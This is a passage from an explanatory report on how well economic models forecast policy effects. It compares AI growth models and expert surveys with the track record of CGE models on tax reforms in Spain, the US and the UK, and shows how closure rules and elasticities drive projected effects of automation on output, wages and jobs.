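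The 4 per cent is not comparable with the WTO's much larger gain for the same year, because Jones and Tonetti's constant growth path already includes automation at its historical pace.

Jones and Tonetti also warn in the draft that "the numbers will change", mainly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated in the past. In a March draft, they call this their "heroic measurement".

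Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. But GATE has bottlenecks too, with an elasticity well below one. The larger difference seems to be the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti base on the past and GATE on the growth of computing power. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar objection to Jones. In Jones's fastest scenario growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30 per cent.

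### No record on AI

Growth models of this kind have no forecasting record on AI. Jones and Tonetti's model reproduces decades of American growth, but they calibrated it to those decades, so the fit is no better evidence of forecasting accuracy than a CGE model's fit to its base year. GATE's figure for investment in 2025, one of the few results anyone can already check, was far too high.

The results also vary far more than those of the CGE studies. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists projections of AI's contribution to annual growth that range from economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to about 30 points in GATE. The definition of AI can also make a large difference. In a RAND growth model, the economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster from 2025 to 2045 if countries embrace autonomous AI agents than if they limit AI to tools.

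Economists have at least learned from the trade record where CGE models fail. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a model of full automation.

### What experts expect

Another method is to ask people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It asked how far AI would progress by 2030, how growth, work and wealth would change by 2030 and 2050, and how six policies would affect those outcomes.

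On average, economists gave a 47 per cent chance to moderate progress, in which AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days and runs research laboratories with some supervision. They gave a 14 per cent chance to rapid progress, in which AI matches a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial work better than people. The remaining 39 per cent went to slower progress. The combined chance of moderate or rapid progress was similar across groups, at 61 per cent among economists, 62 per cent among AI experts, 59 per cent among the public and 55 per cent among the expert forecasters.

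The economists nevertheless expected the economy to stay fairly close to its past trends. Their median forecast was US growth of about 2.5 per cent a year, somewhat above most official forecasts. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 per cent to about 58 per cent by 2050. In their written explanations, they mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

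The researchers also asked the economists for forecasts assuming rapid progress. The median forecast for growth was 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range for 2050 of 1.0 to 7.0 per cent. The median for labour force participation was 55 per cent, with a range of 45.5 to 61 per cent. The economists attributed only about half of the fall in participation to AI, and expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 per cent of the country's wealth by 2050.

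Even the top of the range for growth is less than half the 18 per cent in Korinek and Suh's model, although the rapid scenario comes close to full automation. Either the economists expect obstacles that the model lacks, or they are relying too much on the past. The survey cannot settle this because it records opinions, given before most of 2026's advances in AI. But the answers are dated numerical forecasts, and by 2030 comparing them with the outcomes will show which group came closest.

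### The jobs that were supposed to disappear

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Many people read this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) write that the AI tools of the 2010s raised fears of large job losses, but that widespread effects on employment have not materialised.

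Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might become able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, automation can make a product so much cheaper that people buy far more of it and employment grows. A technology may also cost firms too much, or the law may stop them from using it. A CGE model accounts for demand and cost better than a list of exposed occupations does.

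New occupations are a problem for every method. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic work that systematically predicts them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for hundreds of occupations, but only for those already in its classification. A forecaster who can count only the jobs that AI might remove will tend to be too pessimistic about employment. That tendency is a reason for caution about predictions that wages will collapse, though people who make them can answer that no earlier technology came close to doing everything people do.

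### Combining the two kinds of model

CGE modellers can reply that they can use most of these mechanisms as inputs. A growth model can supply the path of productivity or the share of tasks that AI takes over, and the CGE model can then estimate the effects on each industry and group of workers. WTO economists already enter the shift of tasks to AI this way.

The advantage of CGE models is that their accounts have to balance. If AI investment takes a fifth of the world's output, somebody must consume less or invest less in other things. Data centres need electricity, chips and construction workers, and heavy demand for them raises prices and wages. GATE also limits the world's consumption and investment to its total output, but it has no prices or wages, so it cannot show who gains and who loses.

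Equilibrium theory also allows more unusual features. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) built a small theoretical model in which workers produce the AI that competes with other workers. As AI improves in the model, the wages of people needed to build it rise faster than GDP, the wages of those it can replace fall, and other workers' wages keep pace with GDP. A CGE modeller could add such an AI industry, using data on who works in it.

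Including the feedback is harder. If electricity in the CGE model is too scarce for the planned data centres, AI should progress more slowly than in the growth model. The modeller then has to pass results back and forth until the two models' results are consistent, or build the feedback into a single model.

Extreme growth would also make the calibration less reliable. An economy growing at 18 per cent a year becomes 27 times as large in 20 years. The modeller would have to assume that today's spending patterns and elasticities still applied, even though people that much richer might want very different things. That assumption is much easier to defend for a gain the size of Lennox and Dixon's.

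## Whether the models do better on tax policy

Kehoe assembled much of the evidence against CGE models of trade, but he thinks the models can work well for tax policy. His *Applied General Equilibrium Modeling in Spain and Mexico* (2016) concludes that economists understand public finance far better than international trade. His main evidence is a model of Spain that he helped build in 1985 and 1986. There is little evidence from other countries. Economists have studied the large US tax cut of 2017 closely, but the best-known forecasts of its effects did not come from CGE models, and the UK tax authority's CGE projections are hard to check.

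### Spain's value-added tax

When Spain joined the European Community in January 1986, it replaced several indirect taxes with a value-added tax (VAT) on consumption. One of the old taxes was charged on sales at every stage of production, so firms paid tax on inputs that had already been taxed. Spain also began to lower its trade barriers with the Community, but that change was small compared with the tax reform.

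In *A General Equilibrium Analysis of the Indirect Tax Reform in Spain*, Kehoe, Manrese and colleagues (1988) describe a CGE model with 12 industries and eight types of household, calibrated to 1980. They replaced the old taxes with the official VAT rates of 6, 12 and 33 per cent. They held real wages fixed, so a fall in the demand for workers raised unemployment instead of lowering pay. They also left out tax evasion and warned that this might lead them to overestimate VAT receipts.

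The model showed a large tax increase, but the economy ministry, which was supporting the research, had said publicly that the reform would not raise extra revenue. According to Kehoe, officials used a contract clause to stop the team from publishing its results in Castilian Spanish around the time of the reform, so the team published them in Catalan.

Kehoe, Polo and Sancho (1994), who had all helped to build the model, compared its results with data for 1985–87 in *An Evaluation of the Performance of an Applied General Equilibrium Model* and judged that it had performed well. The table shows how government revenue changed between 1985 and 1986, in per cent of GDP. The "other events" are a halving of the oil price and a severe drought, which the evaluators added to the model afterwards.

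| Source of revenue | Reform only | Other events only | Both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect taxes and subsidies | +3.32 | −0.38 | +2.98 | +2.38 |
| Tariffs | −0.82 | −0.04 | −0.83 | −0.58 |
| Social security payments | −0.19 | −0.03 | −0.22 | +0.04 |
| Direct taxes and transfers | −0.66 | +0.93 | +0.26 | −0.84 |
| Government capital income | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| Correlation with actual changes | 0.99 | −0.70 | 0.92 | |

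The model, rather than the ministry, was right on the question in dispute, but it was less accurate about the amount. It predicted that indirect taxes would rise by 3.32 per cent of GDP, which was two fifths too high, and Polo and Sancho later traced much of the gap to tax evasion. Revenue across all five items rose by 0.87 per cent of GDP, little more than half of the predicted 1.59.

The correlation of 0.99 adds little to this, because it covers only five items and the change in indirect taxes is much larger than the others. A forecaster who predicted a rise in indirect taxes and no change in anything else would have had a correlation of 0.96.

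Consumer prices were a harder test. These are percentage changes relative to the average price level:

| Category | Reform only | Other events only | Both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and soft drinks | −2.3 | +4.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Tobacco and alcohol | +2.5 | +3.1 | +5.8 | +3.9 |
| Clothing | +5.6 | +0.9 | +6.6 | +2.1 |
| Housing | −2.2 | −2.7 | −4.8 | −3.3 |
| Household articles | +2.2 | +0.7 | +2.9 | +0.1 |
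| Medical services | −4.8 | +0.6 | −4.2 | −0.7 |
| Transport | +2.6 | −8.8 | −6.2 | −4.0 |
| Recreation | −1.3 | +1.5 | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| Other services | +1.1 | +1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Weighted correlation with actual changes | −0.08 | 0.87 | 0.94 | |

With the reform alone, the correlation was −0.08. When the evaluators looked at the errors in 1990, they realised that cheap oil had pulled down the price of transport and the drought had pushed up the price of food. Adding both events to the model raised the correlation to 0.94, but the two events alone gave 0.87, with no tax reform in the model. Kehoe called the Spanish results "remarkably accurate" in 1996. In his 2016 lecture he was more careful, saying that the raw price predictions were not very accurate and that the improved results no longer count as predictions because they rely on events that nobody knew about beforehand.

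The model may still have been right about the tax despite the −0.08, because other events can hide the tax's effect on prices. A rough check is to subtract the model's estimate of the effects of oil and drought from the actual price changes, then compare the remainder with the predicted effects of the reform. The remainder has the predicted sign in eight of the nine categories, and its correlation with the predicted effects is about 0.63 if every category counts equally. The sizes match less well, and for clothing and medical services the remainder is only about a quarter of the predicted change. This moderately supports the model, but the check uses only nine numbers and relies on the same model's estimate of the other events.

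The comparative static model also left out the foreign investment that joining the Community brought into Spain after 1986. Kehoe and Gonzalo Fernández de Córdoba later studied this investment with a dynamic model and found that it affected the economy more than the changes in tax and trade policy did.

Few economists have repeated the exercise. One later check, *Validating Policy Induced Economic Change Using Sequential General Equilibrium SAMs* by Cardenete, Lima and Sancho, looked at European Union development funds rather than tax. It started a CGE model of Andalusia from the region's accounts for 2000, added the funds year by year, and reports a very good fit to the accounts for 2005. But it compared whole tables of payments, which are easier to predict than changes like those in the Spanish tables above, because the large entries stay large whatever the policy does.

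### The 2017 tax cuts in the United States

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 cut the top US corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. Three prominent forecasts of its effects used three different methods, none of them a CGE model:

- The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, projected a revenue loss of about $1.5 trillion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act*. Conventional estimates of this kind hold the size of the economy fixed.
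- The White House's Council of Economic Advisers drew on published estimates of how investment and wages respond to tax. It predicted that wages would rise by $4,000 to $9,000 a year.
- The economists Robert Barro and Jason Furman used a long-run growth model with five kinds of capital. It is a general equilibrium model, but without the detailed industries of a CGE model. They projected that capital per worker in the corporate sector would rise by 12.7 per cent if Congress made all the provisions permanent.

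Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and two co-authors reviewed the evidence in 2024. The revenue forecast holds up well. Officials had expected corporate tax revenue to fall by $100 billion to $150 billion a year, and the review estimates a fall of 0.63 per cent of GDP, or roughly $120 billion at 2017 GDP. The wage forecast holds up poorly, since the review puts the long-run gain in labour income at less than $1,000 per employee, under a quarter of the Council's lowest figure. The reviewers' own general equilibrium model, fitted to how firms responded, gives a long-run rise in corporate capital of 7 per cent, a little over half of what Barro and Furman projected.

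Even for revenue, forecasters predicted the law's effect much more accurately than the total. Corporate tax revenue was 36 per cent lower in 2019 than in 2016, after inflation, but it rebounded in 2021 and 2022 because profits rose sharply. In 2018 the Congressional Budget Office had expected profits to fall by 1.25 per cent of GDP over the next four years, but they rose by 1.7 per cent of GDP.

Economists still disagree about what the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act did to investment, so it is hard to score any forecast of its effects. Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors suggest that corporate investment in buildings and equipment rose by about 11 per cent. Gale and Haldeman's *The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* (2021) attributes the growth in investment after 2017 to demand, oil prices and other trends unrelated to the law's incentives. The Congressional Research Service finds no significant effect on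 the economy once it allows for flaws in the studies with the largest estimates. Occhino's *The macroeconomic effects of the tax cuts and jobs act* (2023) uses a dynamic general equilibrium model and finds a small early gain in investment that later turns into a loss.

The dispute is over what would have happened without the law. Total corporate investment after 2017 stayed close to its earlier trend. If that trend would have continued anyway, the law did little. Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors compare firms, find that those with larger tax cuts invested more, and infer that investment would have fallen without the law. Comparing firms seems the better guide because it holds the state of the economy constant, but using the results to estimate a national total still requires a model.

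### Corporation tax in the United Kingdom

HMRC, the UK tax authority, uses a CGE model. Its *Analysis of the dynamic effects of Corporation Tax reductions* (2013) projects the effects of cutting the main rate from 28 per cent in 2010 to 20 per cent in 2015. In the long run, investment would be 2.5 to 4.5 per cent higher and GDP 0.6 to 0.8 per cent higher. The extra activity would bring in enough tax to recover 45 to 60 per cent of the cost, which HMRC put at £7.8 billion a year before these effects.

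That recovery depends almost entirely on the GDP estimate. It is £3.5 billion to £4.7 billion a year, a little over a third of the projected £9.6 billion to £12.2 billion of extra GDP, and would roughly halve if the GDP gain were half as large.

HMRC wrote in 2013 that it was too early to test these results, and later events have made a test harder. The government cut the rate again, to 19 per cent, then raised it to 25 per cent for larger firms in April 2023. The rate was at or below 20 per cent for only eight years, which included Brexit and the pandemic. A gradual effect on GDP of less than 1 per cent would be very hard to find in those data.

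The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster, criticised the government in *CGE modelling of the impact of policy changes* for modelling its tax cuts but not the tax rises and spending cuts that paid for them. The government said it lacked the resources to model the full package, so PwC did it for the OBR without charge. The tax changes taken together had a broadly neutral effect on GDP. The OBR concluded that CGE models were valuable for the medium and long term but of "limited value" for adjusting its short-term forecasts.

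The OBR's forecasts of investment, which did not come from HMRC's model, have also tended to be too high. From 2021 to 2023, firms could deduct 130 per cent of the cost of new machinery from their taxable profits. The OBR first assumed that this would raise business investment by 10 per cent at its peak, then halved the figure. *The impact of corporation tax changes on business investment* (OBR, 2023) cites a later survey that suggests a rise of at least 2 to 3 per cent for a representative firm, and adds that large firms may have responded more.

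The US evidence also casts doubt on HMRC's estimate that about half the cost would be recovered. In the model that Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors fitted to American firms, corporate tax revenue is still 41 per cent lower ten years after the law, and higher personal tax receipts offset only 6.3 per cent of the loss. The two policies differ, and the US law allows firms to deduct investment immediately, so extra investment itself reduces taxable profit. But the gap is large enough to suggest that HMRC's figure was optimistic.

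### Why revenue is easier to predict

Tax revenue is the rate multiplied by the base, which is the income or spending that is taxed. The government sets the rate, so a model only has to predict how the base will change. Suppose a government raises a sales tax from 10 to 15 per cent on spending of £100 billion. A model predicts that spending will fall by 4 per cent, which would give revenue of £14.4 billion. If spending falls by 8 per cent instead, revenue is £13.8 billion. The model predicted only half of the fall in spending, but its revenue forecast is just 4 per cent too high.

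In the Spanish model, the wage assumption affected the revenue forecast much less than the output forecast, so the team could be badly wrong about the labour market and still be roughly right about revenue. The reform lowered GDP by 2.13 per cent with real wages fixed, but by only 0.27 per cent when wages could adjust. Net indirect taxes rose from 14.15 per cent of GDP to 15.87 per cent in one run and 16.05 per cent in the other. These tax figures apparently use a wider definition than the later evaluation does.

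Revenue depends on behaviour as well as accounting, because people change what they buy, earn and report when taxes change. *A general equilibrium evaluation of tax policies in Spain* (Álvarez-Martínez and Polo, 2012) used a CGE model to study the tax rises of 2009 and 2010, and found that each would bring in less than the advance estimates.

A tax change is also easier to model because it is written in law, although even a published rate needs interpretation. The US law cut the top corporate rate by 14 percentage points, but the rate on an extra dollar of profit fell by only about 10 points for the average firm because of deductions and past losses. Estimates of how far the law reduced the cost of investing range from about 4.5 to 10 per cent. Some of the error in investment forecasts therefore came from measuring the shock rather than from modelling its effects.

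Tax reforms also mostly affect things that people already buy. Spain's base-year data recorded what households spent on clothing, so the model could scale that spending up or down when the tax on clothing changed. The trade models failed most clearly on goods that hardly anyone had traded before, and a VAT reform barely tests that weakness. The evaluators also compared consecutive years, whereas the tests of trade agreements cover a decade or more, so other events have far more time to affect the results.

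### What carries over to AI

AI has no counterpart to a published tax rate, and even tax revenue is harder to forecast when AI causes the change. With rates unchanged, the uncertainty is in the tax base, meaning how much people and firms earn and how much of that is wages rather than profits. The unexpected surge in American profits after 2020 shows how wrong forecasts of the tax base can be.

The advantage of dealing with existing goods carries over in part to AI. When a firm uses AI for invoicing or customer service, it changes work that the base-year data already contain. Most of AI's effects over a few years may be of this kind, but new products and occupations have much more time to matter over two decades.

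The most relevant Spanish evidence concerns a drought rather than tax. A drought lowers productivity in farming, and most CGE studies represent AI as a rise in productivity. Once the evaluators put the drought and the oil price into the model, it reproduced most of the pattern of relative prices. This suggests that a CGE model can work out how a known change in productivity affects prices. The evidence is weak, because the evaluators chose the two events after seeing where the model had failed, and it is easy to predict without a model that a drought will raise food prices.

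Kehoe's experience with NAFTA also suggests that a good record on one subject may not carry over to another. Encouraged by their work on tax reforms in Mexico and Spain, he and Jaime Serra-Puche, by then Mexico's trade minister, relied heavily on similar models to evaluate the agreement. Their team forecast a substantial increase in Mexico's economic growth, which did not happen.

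## How much of the answer is decided by closure rules

In Kehoe's model of Spain, the same tax reform lowered GDP much more with fixed real wages than with flexible ones. The only difference was the closure rule, which specifies the variables that are fixed from outside the model. Every equilibrium study of AI also needs a closure rule, and some of the most reassuring results about jobs follow directly from it.

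### One condition too many

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1963 that a simple model of a whole economy can contain more conditions than unknowns. No set of prices and quantities then satisfies all the conditions, so modellers have to choose which condition to drop.

Consider again an economy that produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. Workers spend everything they earn and owners save half of their income, so saving is 20. If everyone has a job, the available workers and machines determine output. If firms also pay workers what the last one hired adds to output, wages and profits are settled too. Saving then has to be 20, and in equilibrium investment has to equal saving. Now suppose that firms and the government have already decided to invest 24. The conditions contradict each other, so the modeller has to let something give way:

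- Investment falls back to 20, because no more saving is available.
- Owners save 60 per cent of their income instead of half. Johansen made a similar choice, with all saving rates moving in proportion.
- Firms hire unemployed workers until output reaches 120, at which point owners save 24. This is the Keynesian answer. With the production function used below, it takes over a third more workers.
- Prices rise faster than wages until profits reach 48 and wages have fallen to 52. Economists associate this mechanism, forced saving, with Nicholas Kaldor.
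- Foreigners lend the missing 4, and the country runs a larger trade deficit.

A full CGE model contains several balances of this kind, and each needs its own rule.

| Balance | A common choice | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Saving and investment | Saving determines investment | Investment stays fixed, and saving rates or incomes adjust |
| Labour market | Employment stays fixed, and wages adjust | Wages stay fixed, and employment adjusts |
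| Government | Tax rates stay fixed, and the deficit adjusts | The deficit stays fixed, and taxes or spending adjust |
| Foreign trade | The trade balance stays fixed, and the exchange rate adjusts | The exchange rate stays fixed, and the trade balance adjusts |

### One shock under three closures

Suppose that AI raises productivity by 10 per cent in an economy with this production function:

output = productivity × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

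If capital and employment stay fixed, output rises by 10 per cent.

If the return on capital stays fixed instead, investors add capital until the return is back where it started. The return is 0.4 × output ÷ capital, so capital has to grow by the same factor as output. Calling that factor g:

g = 1.1 × g^0.4, so g = 1.1^(1/0.6) = 1.172

Output rises by 17.2 per cent, although the technology is no better than before.

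In the third case, capital and total demand stay fixed, while employment can change. Firms cannot sell more than before, so they produce the same output with fewer people. Labour^0.6 falls by a factor of 1.1, so employment falls by 14.7 per cent.

| Fixed from outside | Output | Capital | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and employment | +10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Return on capital and employment | +17.2% | +17.2% | 0 |
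| Capital and total demand | 0 | 0 | −14.7% |

The third closure is extreme, because higher productivity usually raises somebody's income and some of that income gets spent. But demand has to grow by the full 10 per cent to keep everyone employed. If it grows by 5 per cent, employment still falls by 7.5 per cent. A standard CGE model rules out this outcome, because wages and prices adjust until all the workers have jobs and buyers take all the output.

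The second closure is the usual one for the long run. The OECD paper *AI Meets Trade* uses something close to it, multiplying its income gains by 1.5 to allow for new investment. For small productivity gains, a fixed return on capital gives exactly that multiplier if workers receive two thirds of income.

The result also depends on who owns the new capital. If foreigners own all of it, they receive 40 per cent of the extra output, or 6.9 percentage points of the 17.2 per cent increase. Residents' income then rises by only 10.3 per cent, hardly more than with no new capital.

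### An export drive that shrinks the economy

Development economists argued about closure rules long before anyone modelled AI. In the 1970s, Irma Adelman and Sherman Robinson built a CGE model of South Korea, and Frank Lysy and Lance Taylor built one of Brazil. Both teams wanted to know whether policy could change the distribution of income, and many readers thought their answers conflicted. In their 1979 article "Vanishing income redistributions", Taylor and Lysy argued that the results depended mainly on how a model makes saving equal investment.

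In *Macroeconomic Adjustment and Income Distribution*, Adelman and Robinson (1987) examined that claim by building one model with interchangeable closures and running it on data for both countries. In one experiment, Brazil doubles its exports, imports more freely and adds 12 per cent to its capital stock. Before these changes, its Gini index of inequality was 0.509.

| Closure for Brazil | GDP | Employment | Real wage | Gini index |
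|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full employment (four versions) | +11% | 0 | +10% | 0.500–0.511 |
| Fixed money wage, flexible exchange rate | −9% | −36% | +40% | 0.506 |
| Fixed money wage, fixed exchange rate | +14% | +11% | +2% | 0.510 |

The result in the second row follows from the closure rules, even though it looks absurd. The export drive generates more saving than planned investment can absorb. Because investment and the trade balance are both set outside the model, income has to fall until saving falls to match. Prices drop by 28 per cent while money wages stay fixed, so labour becomes 40 per cent more expensive in real terms and firms dismiss over a third of their workers. In the third row the trade balance can adjust instead, and the economy booms. The rule for foreign trade therefore matters more here than the choice between full employment and fixed wages.

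Adelman and Robinson did not find the Keynesian versions believable. In another experiment, raising Brazilian investment by 10 per cent increased GDP by 17 per cent and employment by 46 per cent. They called the underlying multiplier of 9.6 unrealistically large. They also warned against using such a short-run mechanism in a model meant to cover five or ten years.

Adelman and Robinson's results on income distribution contradict the stronger versions of the claim about closures. The Gini index barely moves in any row of their tables, and the share of wages in GDP stays between 42 and 43 per cent. This stability is partly because they fixed the degree of inequality within each social group beforehand. The makeup of the poor changes much more. Small farmers were 23 per cent of Brazil's poor at the start, 48 per cent in the version where GDP fell and 17 per cent in the version where it grew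 most. Adelman and Robinson were also defending their own earlier model, though their tables support their conclusion on overall inequality.

### The proposed EU–US trade agreement

The same argument reached a wider public in 2014, when the European Union and the United States were negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP). In the most influential projection, the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), which had worked for the European Commission, estimated that the gain by 2027 would be about 0.5 per cent of GDP for the EU and 0.4 per cent for the United States. Social Europe's *TTIP and the War of Trade Models* explains that CEPR used a standard CGE model with full employment and, in most industries, perfect competition. Two other CGE studies projected gains of 0.3 per cent for the EU.

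In *The Trans-Atlantic Trade and Investment Partnership*, Capaldo (2014) accepted these studies' projections of transatlantic trade growth but put them into the United Nations Global Policy Model, in which demand determines output and employment. The model projected that the EU would lose 583,000 jobs by 2025, and that GDP would fall by 0.48 per cent in France, 0.29 per cent in Germany and 0.50 per cent in a group of northern European countries. In the United States, GDP would rise by 0.36 per cent and employment by 784,000 jobs.

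Two rules, one on employment and one on the trade balance, account for much of the reversal. The CEPR study and one of the others hold the supply of labour fixed and let wages move until everyone has work, which, as Capaldo points out, excludes job losses by assumption. Capaldo also lets the trade balance change, and Europe's worsens by as much as 2.07 per cent of GDP in the northern group. Fixing the trade balance would rule out such a loss.

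Politicians also promised that the agreement would create jobs. According to an essay published by the Cato Institute, Karel De Gucht, then the EU's trade commissioner, called it "the cheapest stimulus package you can imagine". A stimulus puts unemployed people to work, but a model with a fixed number of workers has no unemployed people to hire. The CEPR figures were therefore not evidence of how the agreement would affect European jobs.

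The losses Capaldo projects also depend on assumptions. In the baseline, European governments maintain austerity for a decade. Firms and governments respond to foreign competition by holding down labour costs, which cuts wages as a share of GDP and so weakens demand. In the results for Britain, GDP falls by only 0.07 per cent and employment by 3,000 jobs, but income per employee falls by €4,245. Nearly all of that fall in income must come from a shift of 7 per cent of GDP from wages to profits, which results largely from the assumption about labour costs.

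In *"Splendid Isolation" as Trade Policy* (2015), Matthias Bauer and Fredrik Erixon of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, call the study's results neither reliable nor realistic, place it at the extreme end of trade estimates and accuse it of "crude Keynesianism". Their objection to a demand-driven model is persuasive for 2025, because demand can stay too low for ten years only if central banks and governments fail to respond throughout. It is weaker for the first years of an agreement that takes effect in a slump. The EU and the US never concluded TTIP, so neither projection can be checked against an actual outcome.

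### Where Australia's extra capital comes from

For Australia, Lennox and Dixon use the second closure from the productivity example and also fix the trade balance. Technical change directly contributes 10.1 points of GDP growth, and added capital contributes another 19.7. Most of the capital contribution, 12.3 points, comes from buildings, vehicles and other assets not used for automation. Equipment for newly automated tasks adds 6.1 points, and equipment for tasks that machines already did adds 1.2.

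In the example, a 10 per cent productivity gain raised output by 17.2 per cent. Lennox and Dixon get much more growth from a similar gain, mainly because automation increases the weight of capital in production, so firms want more capital for each unit of output even if the return on capital is unchanged.

In the model, households provide the extra capital by saving more. Their saving rate rises by whatever amount keeps the return on capital constant, and investment grows by about half. The saving rate has to stay higher because a larger stock of buildings and machines needs more replacement every year, so consumption grows much less than GDP. Consumption accounts for 10.8 points of the GDP gain, investment for 16.5 and net trade for 2.5.

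Lennox and Dixon acknowledge that the world may not save enough to support this much investment at an unchanged return. They also expect Australia to rely heavily on foreign investors, whose profits would leave the country. They avoid this outflow in their calculation by assuming that Australia's net foreign assets or debts stay constant relative to GDP, so Australians in effect save enough to match the extra capital. If Australians saved less, GDP could still rise by 29.8 per cent, but residents would keep less of it.

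The fixed return also fits badly with the assumption that other countries adopt AI too and buy more Australian exports. Those countries would presumably want more equipment and buildings as well, and would compete for the same savings. One small country can borrow more without affecting the world return, but if all countries did so at once, the return would rise. A higher return would mean less added capital and a smaller gain in GDP.

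How much smaller is unknown, because all nine alternative runs keep the same closure. They vary the productivity gains, the elasticities, foreign demand and AI's effect on existing equipment. The published range for the GDP gain therefore leaves out the uncertainty about capital. The 10.1 per cent figure can't be taken as the result for an Australia without new capital, because firms would automate fewer tasks if equipment were scarce and expensive, and that would change the direct gain too.

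### One automation shock with and without new capital

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that is missing for Australia, using a smaller model of the European Union. The model has two sectors, private firms and tax-funded public services such as health care and education, and everyone stays employed throughout. In the main version, firms can rent any amount of capital at a fixed world price. The benchmark shock raises the share of tasks done by machines by 5 percentage points in private firms and 2.5 points in public services, and each newly automated task initially costs 20 per cent less.

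The table shows the effects of the same shock when the price of capital is fixed and when the amount of capital is fixed. The deficit figures are changes in percentage points of value added, a measure close to GDP. The output and wage figures are for when public services grow with demand.

| Result for the EU | Price of capital fixed | Capital stock fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +12.3% | +0.6% |
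| Wage | +2.8% | −9.4% |
| Deficit if public services grow with demand | +0.87 | +0.47 |
| Deficit if public services stay constant | −1.54 | −0.34 |

Automating about 4.5 per cent of the economy's tasks at a saving of 20 per cent adds only about 1 per cent to output. The rest of the 12.3 per cent gain comes from a capital stock that grows by 23 per cent. With no new capital, firms can automate more tasks only by moving machines from tasks they already do. The rental price of capital then rises by about 9 per cent, and the saving per task shrinks from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent. Displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down.

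Bastani and colleagues suggest treating the fixed capital stock as the short run and the fixed price as the long run, although their model does not describe the years in between. On that reading, wages would first fall and later recover to slightly above their starting point, so a forecast of "higher wages" could be wrong for 2030 but right for 2045. They also caution that a fixed price may overstate the growth of capital and output for the EU as a whole, since automation in many countries at once could raise the world price.

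Their deficit figures show how much the closure rule for government matters. If public services grow with demand, automation increases the deficit, mainly because income shifts from wages to capital, which is taxed less. If public services stay at their previous level, the deficit shrinks. The closure rule for capital changes the size of these effects but not their direction. A finance minister who is told that AI will reduce the deficit should therefore ask what the modeller assumed about public services.

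Ownership matters even more here than in Australia. Workers receive 52 per cent of value added, so a wage gain of 2.8 per cent is worth about 1.5 per cent of the total. If foreign investors own all the added capital, residents gain roughly that much and no more, although the economy grows by about 12 per cent. The deficit then rises by 2.9 points under both rules for public services, if countries tax capital income where the owner lives. Even with domestic owners, 12.3 per cent overstates the improvement in living standards, because the model treats some output as consumption when in reality it would go to replacing worn-out machines.

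### Which AI results are assumptions

Lennox and Dixon state that their model has no unemployment and that nobody in it chooses to work more or less, so it cannot be cited as evidence that AI will cause no lasting job losses. They made this choice, a common one in CGE work, to study how people move between jobs. The same limit applies to the model used by Bastani and colleagues, who think it plausible that automation will reduce employment and say that their results would then understate the pressure on public budgets. Whether displaced workers find other work has to be judged from evidence on past shocks. EY's projection of extra Australian jobs comes from a model that evidently lets employment change, so the number depends on how EY expects people to respond to higher wages or demand.

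Fixing total employment also affects the results for individual occupations. Every clerical worker who loses a job in Lennox and Dixon's results has to move to another occupation, which accounts for part of the projected gain in technicians and tradespeople. If some of these workers retired early or stayed unemployed, fewer would be available for the trades, even if the model were right about which jobs AI affects.

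The model also prevents the trade balance from worsening relative to GDP, however much AI equipment Australia imports. It makes exports grow enough to pay for the equipment, with export prices falling if necessary.

The general rise in wages is a result of the model rather than an assumption, but it depends on the supply of capital. The European comparison shows that wages can fall instead. A fall of 9 per cent is less likely in the Australian model, where most AI use makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, but nobody has published a run with fixed capital that would settle the question.

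In the European model, the labour share falls by roughly 4.6 percentage points under both closures, with or without new capital. That agreement is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because Bastani and colleagues chose a production function in which a sector's labour share falls by one point for every percentage point of its tasks that machines take over. With a different elasticity of substitution between tasks, the fall could be larger or smaller.

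## How much depends on elasticities, and how well they are known

Elasticities describe how people and firms behave, so economists can in principle measure them, unlike closure rules, which modellers choose. Economists have spent decades measuring the elasticities in trade models but have hardly any direct measurements for AI, even though a single unmeasured elasticity can determine whether AI raises or lowers wages.

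In the earlier example, removing a 10 per cent tariff raised imports relative to domestically made goods by 61 per cent at an Armington elasticity of 5. The rise would be 21 per cent at an elasticity of 2 and 114 per cent at 8.

The elasticity can also affect whether a country gains from an agreement. In 2003, two modelling studies of a proposed Australia–US trade agreement disagreed about whether Australia would benefit. As Hertel, Hummels and colleagues recount in *How confident can we be of CGE-based assessments of Free Trade Agreements?* (2007), a newspaper attributed the disagreement first to different assumptions about services and then to different Armington elasticities.

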